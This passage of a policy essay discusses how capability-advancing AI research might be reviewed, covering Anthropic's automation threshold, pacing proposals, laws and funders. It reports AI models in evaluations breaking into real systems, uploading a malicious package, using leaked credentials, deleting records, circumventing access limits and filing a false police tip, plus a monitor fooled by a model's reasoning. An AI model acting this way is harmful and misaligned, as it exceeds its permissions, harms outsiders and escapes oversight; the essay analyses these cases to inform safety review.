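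In July Anthropic narrowed the test. It does not count the threshold as met if AI tools only maintain a pace of progress that would have slowed without them. Half of a developer's progress could then come from AI without meeting the threshold. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace does not suggest, and admits that the idea has been hard to turn into a test.

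On November 5, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive access to Anthropic's private data. METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The same day, ABC 10 News ran an Associated Press story, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), about an independent analysis that found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

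Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day before the filing, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain.

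Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The difference matters because Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. The November decision named no such model, so it may not have made that review compulsory. Meeting the threshold also does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans for this stage include logging and analyzing all critical AI development work, ambitious security research, and regular tests of how its models behave.

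### The delays of November 2026

Anthropic did slow down in some respects. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation and announced several voluntary steps:

- The company delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that it will wait longer if its safety and security work is not ready by then.
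- For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures can catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The 14-day wait is unusual because it depends on the purpose of the research. Someone at Anthropic has to decide whether a project aims at capabilities or at something else, such as safety, and many projects serve both purposes. A better way to find errors in a model's reasoning could make the model safer and also help train a stronger one. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment, which does not specify who classifies the projects.

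Häggström thought the offer hopelessly small. Amodei had himself recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days. The forecasting group AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI might automate its own development, put numbers on all these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave these median estimates, all of them very uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to AI that can fully automate AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
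|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimated that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspected that the model's figure was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

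Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers who cannot use the newest model keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their result does not independently support Lifland's.

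Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Losing six weeks to a rival can hurt a company even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives, which is what Lifland was measuring. The forecasts also leave out whatever Anthropic achieves with the time, which it wanted mainly to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended.

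Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up in its announced six-week pause on pretraining. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether the company might just have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky, because an employee would probably expose it.

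### Proposals for shared limits

Many people at frontier AI companies think no company can slow down much on its own. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic intends to publish its own policy proposal on the speed of research.

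On the same day that Amodei made his proposal, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. A lower score generally means a more capable model.

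Pachocki acknowledged, among other problems, that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements made after pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought such a limit would be better than nothing but worse than the alternatives, and added that companies could cheat. A company could presumably build a very capable model that never learned to use the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text worse but be just as dangerous.

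On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on measurement. But he argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable, and that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. So even if everyone obeyed a limit, it might redirect capability-advancing research without slowing it much.

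In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the research more directly. Companies would disclose how much of their computing power goes to capabilities research, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and the companies would keep that share below a cap. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. The auditor would have the same trouble as Anthropic in deciding which experiments count as capabilities research, and its task would be harder because a company would have more computing power left under the cap each time it persuaded the auditor that an experiment was about safety.

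### Who can check the companies

The companies make all the decisions described so far, and they have money at stake in them. Outside reviewers could make up for some of this if they have good access and can speak freely, though none of the reviewers described here can stop a project. Anthropic's policy bars its reviewers from having a financial interest in the company and requires the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve them. They must keep trade secrets but may publish criticism. METR's November review followed similar terms. Anthropic could remove private information, and METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing information. Amodei writes that Anthropic has also started working with "embedded" evaluators, who have roughly the access of an employee.

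A dispute at OpenAI shows how much outside reviewers may depend on the staff they talk to. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, an outside reviewer, was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

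The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reason to punish careless handling of secrets, especially when a leak might help someone steal a model. But if researchers are unsure what they may tell an evaluator, they will probably share less, whatever OpenAI intended. No rule requires a developer's safety committee to include an outside member, although an IRB must have one.

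### What the law reaches before release

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 largely exempts research. It does not apply to AI developed and used only for scientific research, or to research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market or into service. The main exception is testing in real-world conditions.

The Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models start somewhat earlier. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation, which may be before training ends. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main training run. But these duties fall on companies that put a model on the European market. The Act's preamble indicates that they do not apply to a model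 used purely for internal processes, if it is not essential to a product or service and does not affect people's rights. A developer that used its best model only internally, to design the next one, could try to rely on this exemption, although a regulator might answer that the work was essential to its next product.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more explicitly. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must review their safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks of internal use, normally every three months. The public does not see those summaries. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but the law does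 not let any official forbid a training run or an experiment.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR, so a researcher in Korbak's position probably could not rely on that protection for what he told METR.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's SB 53 more closely, and the amendments removed the ban. Like SB 53, the amended act requires developers to plan for risk and report serious incidents, but lets them choose what research to do.

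Amodei wants companies to assess risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and wants the government to be able to block either. That would give officials a veto over some research before release, which none of these three laws does. Lifland supports the idea but expects officials to face contested judgment calls, because the science of assessing these risks is still poor. The AAUP made much the same complaint about asking IRBs to forecast harm.

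### What funders ask

Funders can review research earlier than a safety framework allows, because they see a proposal before there is a model to test. In section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF) to bring ethical and societal considerations into how it handles research proposals. The NSF asked for public comments in 2024, and the replies included Stanford's account of its Ethics and Society Review. The agency does not appear to have made such a review a general requirement since then.

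The European Union's research program, Horizon Europe, asks more of applicants, who must say whether their results could be misused. If a project involves AI, they must also consider whether it, or plausible unintended uses of it, could harm society, for instance through mass surveillance or effects on jobs and democracy. Ethics experts examine proposals that raise serious issues and can add conditions to the grant. This process reviews societal effects, though not under that name, and it also applies to European companies that take the money.

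Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council expects the researchers it funds to think ahead about the effects of their work and discuss those effects with others, but lets the researchers decide how. The private funders Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Schmidt Sciences both support AI safety research and choose grants partly for their expected benefit to society. Neither appears to publish a procedure for checking whether a safety project might also make AI systems more capable.

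## What the record implies for reviewing capability-advancing AI research

The record supports reviewing some AI research before it starts, as long as reviewers look for a few named dangers, work to a deadline and check what experimental systems can reach. It gives much less support to a general review of AI's effects on society. Reviewers who weighed such effects often had to take political sides, and nobody has checked whether their forecasts came true.

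### How far the analogy with research on people holds

The case for the long-range effects clause is strongest when a harm arises after the research, someone accountable can still prevent it, and people disagree about whether it is a harm. A study that might lead to lower welfare benefits meets all three conditions, but frontier AI research often fails at least one.

Some AI research has harmed outsiders while it was still under way. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had broken into real systems in four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed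 the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but outsiders cannot easily check that judgment because it did not name the organizations, partly at their request.

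One organization, the Philadelphia police, was publicly identified. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates to October 7.

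The false tip is much more like the professor's false letters to restaurants than like advertisers' use of memory research. Its harm comes from conducting the research, and the long-range effects clause never excluded that kind of harm. IRBs still would not have reviewed these experiments, because they had no human subjects.

A reviewer could probably have foreseen the Philadelphia problem from a one-paragraph plan, because an agent that performs tasks on random websites will eventually reach a form where a false entry matters. The break-ins were harder to foresee because the models were supposed to have no internet access. Testing the connection would have revealed the error, which was not visible in the plan. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

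Whether anyone can still catch a downstream harm depends on what the research produces. If it produces a model that a company runs on its own computers, the company or a government can withdraw it. Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026 during a dispute with the US administration. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the dispute to personality clashes. The White House said officials had earlier threatened export controls when they learned that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to the company's Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without any such threat. The dispute is evidence that officials can act after a model exists, and that personal relations can affect what they do.

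Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are public. Research ideas are also hard to take back. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no reliable way to detect everyone who has that much. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to advance the frontier eventually needs to run a much larger experiment. A regulator could notice that experiment, so most ideas still have to pass a later checkpoint.

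The political objection to review is strong for some AI harms and weak for others. Hardly anyone would defend helping an amateur make a biological weapon. People disagree about whether software that replaces office workers is harmful, and a panel that could block research on such software would be making economic policy. The 1985 experiment is good reason to doubt that a panel would do this neutrally. AI that speeds up AI research falls in between. Most people would call losing control of it a disaster, but they disagree about how likely that is and about how much good faster progress would do.

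| Possible harm | When it arises | Who could still prevent it after the research | Do people agree it is harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model under test breaks into a stranger's computer | During the research | Nobody | Yes |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | After release or theft | The developer or a government, unless copies are already public | Yes |
| A new training method speeds up progress everywhere | After other developers adopt it | Whoever controls large training runs | Only partly |
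| A product replaces office workers | After employers adopt it | Employers, legislators and voters | No |

The arguments for the clause therefore apply well to job losses and hardly at all to break-ins. For weapons, how well they apply depends on whether the developer keeps control of the model.

### Projects, models or uses

People who want to reduce these dangers disagree about whether to control research projects, models or the uses of models.

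The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that ethics committees review AI projects before they begin, and review high-risk projects again later. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) goes further and proposes review bodies with veto power, modeled partly on IRBs. These bodies would review work before publication and draw members from varied fields, and funding would depend on accepting their authority. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a stricter setting in which countries have agreed to ban some AI research. He lists 28 ways to check that they are complying, one of which is to have organizations register related research plans for review.

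The best objection is that reviewers cannot tell beforehand which ideas will matter. A change to how a model stores its intermediate results might save a little computing power or make a far more capable model possible. Supporters of review can reply that reviewers need not forecast every use and can instead ask about things researchers know before they start, such as whether a project trains a model to find exploitable flaws in software or lets an agent act on live websites. This reply works well for hazardous tests and narrow, dangerous skills, but poorly for general methods, which improve many skills at once and make up much of capability-advancing research.

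Limits on models avoid some of this guesswork. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first be required to notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Regulators might later require a "safety case", a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually approve runs in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Amodei's proposal would also limit models, by letting the government block their training or internal use. Frontier training runs are few and expensive, and companies plan them long in advance, so a regulator could do much of the assessment without delaying them.

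Scher objects that limits on computing power alone leave progress in algorithms and data untouched. If researchers keep making training more efficient, a run below the legal limit will eventually produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent. Tests of the finished model can also fail, as when Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of how badly its models could behave. Supporters can answer that an idea usually has to go into a model before it can hurt anyone, and that testing the model measures the combined effect of many small improvements that no project reviewer could have judged one by one. That is persuasive for general capability, provided that the limits depend on what a model can do as well as on the computing power used to train it, and that they cover internal use.

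The remaining position, leaving research free and regulating how its results are used, is closest to the clause. The computer scientist Andrew Ng took this position in 2024, when he opposed a California bill on frontier models because it would regulate the technology instead of its applications. Like Hamburger's case against licensing, the position depends on the government being able to protect society afterwards.

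That assumption is the weak point. When a company uses its best model to design the next one, there are no customers for a regulator to protect, and a criminal who has downloaded a model will not apply for a permit. A defender of Ng's position could reply that hacking and making weapons are already crimes, and that the police can enforce those laws without anyone licensing research. But punishment deters only people who choose to commit a crime, and in the PyPI incident no person had decided to attack anybody. After a large enough disaster, prosecution would also come too late to help.

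A government could combine rules about use, limits on models, and project review. Rules about use suit job losses and political persuasion, because legislators can respond to effects they can see and voters can replace the legislators. Limits on models suit general capability. Project review would then only need to check hazardous experiments and the few lines of research aimed at a specific dangerous skill.

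### Competition and secrecy

A developer that delays its own projects may fall behind one that does not, which is the usual reason for wanting governments to set the rules. But one company's caution can also put pressure on another to do the same. For example, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, cited OpenAI's paused training run in a letter to Anthropic and asked whether Anthropic would hold off on comparable runs until METR had finished investigating the break-ins.

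Government decisions can distort competition too, especially when officials settle each case in private. In early July 2026, Anthropic's models had been revived through talks with the White House, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was still on hold. OpenAI could not see what its rival was discussing, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The companies' models may have deserved different treatment, but without written criteria neither company could know whether they did.

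Review may also favor incumbents, because a large developer can hire people to write safety cases, while a start-up or university laboratory may have nobody to spare. Rules that apply only above a high level of computing power exempt small groups, but also miss the small experiments that produce many useful ideas. Limiting project review to hazardous experiments would ease this problem, because a small group that tests nothing dangerous would have no paperwork. Regulators should also avoid filling review panels with employees of established companies, who would learn their competitors' plans.

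Companies have an interest in secrecy, but secrecy makes their own reviews hard to trust. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that many corporate ethics committees publish neither their procedures nor their decisions, and use strict confidentiality agreements to control the role of outside experts. It also gave examples of unethical research that corporate laboratories had approved, including a Google paper that contributed to the surveillance of China's Uighur population.

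A company can show outsiders its secrets under the right terms. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to records for an investigation of the break-ins, and to let employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. But METR is examining past events. A new training method is most valuable before competitors hear of it, so a company will be more reluctant to show an outsider its plans.

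Scher suggests software that reads a company's code and reports to inspectors only whether the code breaks a rule. He acknowledges that the AI reading the code might be manipulated, or might try to sabotage the check. Anthropic's experience gives some grounds for that worry. When it tested a new kind of monitor on records of the break-ins, the monitor missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

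### Why safety research needs checking too

An exemption for safety research would have covered all four break-ins. They happened in evaluations that Anthropic regularly runs to find out how dangerous a model is before releasing it. As is usual in such tests, the company had switched off the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its public products.

Safety research can also raise capability. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced its models' tendency to read evidence in whatever way justified their actions. A model that weighs evidence more fairly is safer and probably also a better researcher. Exempting safety research from review would also tempt teams to describe capability projects as safety projects.

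The federal pathogen policy of July 2026 avoids part of this problem by covering experiments that carry a substantial risk of a listed effect, whatever their aim. An AI review could do the same and review safety projects first. It should also weigh each project's benefits, because a reviewer who looked only at capability would reject a project that made models slightly more capable but much easier to supervise, even if it reduced the overall danger.

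### Design choices drawn from past cases

The trigger for review should be written down and narrow enough that two people would usually apply it the same way. The two committees that read the same NeurIPS papers in 2021 mostly flagged different ones, and unclear wording contributed to the dispute over coronavirus research in Wuhan. An AI developer could use factual triggers, such as whether an experiment lets a model act on live websites or runs it with its usual safeguards off. Some researchers will design projects to stay just outside any narrow rule, so spot checks like the audits in the new pathogen policy would help.

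The rules should name the harms that count. A short list might include weapons capable of mass casualties, unauthorized access to computers, and models that evade human control. "Harm to society" should not be on it, because the phrase is so vague that reviewers could use it to block research whose politics they dislike. But a fixed list will miss some dangers. The National Commission found that almost nobody had foreseen the concern over recombinant DNA. Reviewers should therefore be able to propose additions, but not to invent a new ground for refusing a project already under review.

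Review should come before researchers have made the decisions it might change. Most of the ICLR authors whom Nishi and colleagues traced did not change their finished research after an ethics flag. But one early review is not enough, as the Ada Lovelace Institute warned. A natural time for a second review is during large-scale testing, when researchers learn whether a small result matters.

Each review needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the reviewers miss it. The past cases conflict on what that rule should be. The long block on federal IVF funding after the Ethics Advisory Board lapsed suggests that a missed deadline should count as approval. The same rule would be reckless for research on a virus that could cause a pandemic, because dangerous work would go ahead whenever reviewers were overworked. An official who wanted the work approved could also leave the board's seats empty,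 just as an opponent of IVF could do to block funding.

For AI research, what happens when reviewers miss a deadline could depend on whether a mistake is reversible. If a team wants to test a training method on a small model with no outside connections, silence after ten working days could count as approval. If the team wants to give a model live internet access with its safeguards off, the project should wait, but a missed deadline should pass the decision to a named executive or official, who must answer in writing within a week. That person might also fail to answer, but everyone would know who was responsible for the delay.

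Management should not be able to dismiss reviewers for unwelcome decisions. A reviewer who can lose a job over a decision has a reason to be cautious about displeasing management, whatever happened in OpenAI's unresolved dispute with the three safety researchers it fired. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* notes that institutional culture can undermine an IRB's authority even where formal rules forbid retaliation. Scher mentions a stronger arrangement in another industry, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept its own full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

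Independence is also risky, because reviewers whom nobody can remove may start enforcing their own opinions. The fetal tissue board of 2020 reflected one administration's views, but permanent members would have kept those views in place after the election. Staggered fixed terms, with removal only for stated misconduct, would be a reasonable compromise.

A refusal should come with written reasons. Judge Young could examine the canceled NIH grants in 2025 because the law required federal agencies to explain their decisions. Written reasons would also let someone check later whether the harm reviewers feared was realistic. A company could keep the technical details confidential and publish the rest, as it already does with parts of its risk reports.

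Researchers should be able to appeal a review board's decision. The group that wanted to test breast milk in Alaska spent years reapplying to the same board, which no official could overrule. But if only applicants can appeal, every appeal will be in favor of approval. The people at risk from a dangerous project will not know that it exists and so cannot contest its approval, which is why a reviewer who was outvoted should also be able to appeal.

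Finally, the rules should expire unless someone renews them. The IVF rule stayed in force for years after its board was gone, whereas NIH kept its recombinant DNA guidelines up to date. Expiry can also leave a gap, like the one that followed the withdrawal of a pathogen policy in 2025, when scientists waited more than a year for its replacement. The rules should therefore state what applies if nobody renews them in time. For hazardous AI tests, a basic requirement to isolate the experiment could remain in force while the rest lapsed.

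### A worked example of the cost of false alarms

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer plans 200 research projects in a year, of which four are dangerous in one of the listed ways. A screen catches 75 percent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. It finds three dangerous projects, misses one, and flags about 20 of the 196 harmless ones. If each flagged project waits six weeks for a full review, the harmless projects lose about 118 weeks in total.

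Now suppose that a clearer trigger cuts the wrong flags to 2 percent while still catching three of the four dangerous projects:

| | 10% wrongly flagged | 2% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous projects found | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Harmless projects flagged | About 20 | About 4 |
| Project-weeks lost on harmless work | About 118 | About 24 |
| Project-weeks lost per dangerous project found | About 39 | About 8 |
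| Share of flagged projects that are dangerous | About 13% | About 43% |

The lower rate saves about 94 project-weeks. It would probably also lead reviewers to read each flagged project more carefully, because nearly half of them would be dangerous. When seven out of eight are harmless, reviewers soon start to treat a flag as a formality.

A narrower trigger usually misses more dangerous projects, though. If cutting the wrong flags to 2 percent also lowered the catch rate to 50 percent, the developer would save the same 94 project-weeks but miss two dangerous projects instead of one. That might be acceptable if the danger is another false tip on a police website, but hardly if it is help with a biological weapon. A developer could reasonably use a broad trigger for weapons and a narrower one for minor mishaps.

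Reviewing in two steps would reduce the delay without changing the trigger. Suppose every flagged project gets a one-week check that clears three-quarters of the harmless ones, and only the rest wait the other five weeks. With 10 percent wrongly flagged, the time lost falls from 118 project-weeks to about 44. This works only if the quick check does not clear a dangerous project by mistake.

The result also depends on how common dangerous projects are, which nobody knows. If one project in 200 were dangerous instead of four, harmless projects would lose about 159 project-weeks for each dangerous project found by the screen with 10 percent wrong flags. A developer that adopted such a screen should therefore count its flags, record what became of them, and drop the triggers that find no dangerous projects.

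Project-weeks are a crude measure because researchers can do other work while they wait, and finding a dangerous project helps only if the team then changes it. Two hundred projects may also be far too few. Scher expects AI systems to perform a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect. No panel could read every experiment that thousands of agents run in a day. People would have to approve lines of research and limits on the agents' work, and use software to monitor individual experiments.

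### What developers and funders can each do

A developer can see all its own projects, including those too small for outsiders to notice, and can cut off a team's computing power the same day. It can start by reviewing for harm caused by how research is conducted, where the case for review is strongest and the burden is low. Before a test begins, someone outside the team can confirm what the model can access, who is monitoring it, and how to stop it. A developer can apply the same rules to contractors. One outside partner built all the evaluations in which the four break-ins occurred, and Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

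An AI developer cannot credibly certify its own restraint or bind its competitors. If they carried on, reviewing general methods for their effect on the pace of AI progress would hurt the developer more and achieve less, so it has good reason to wait for a shared rule before starting such reviews. This is not a reason to delay checking that a test is disconnected from the internet.

A funder sees far fewer projects, but it sees them as proposals and can refuse to pay. It can ask all applicants, including those who describe their work as safety research, what their work might enable a model to do. It can also pay for a panel that several small laboratories share, since few of them could afford their own expert reviewers. Stanford's review keeps no leverage after the award, but a funder could keep some by holding back the last payment until the researchers report on what they promised.

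Funders could also pay for research that would improve review, such as a follow-up study of the 2020 NeurIPS impact statements. The study would cost little compared with a training run, and companies have no commercial reason to do it.

A funder's conditions apply only to research it funds, so they stopped applying to IVF when it moved to private clinics. AI researchers can do without a funder even more easily, because companies are eager to hire them and an early experiment may need only a few chips. If a funder imposes slow or vague conditions on capability-advancing research, some applicants will probably take the same project to a company, where the funder can't ask them anything.
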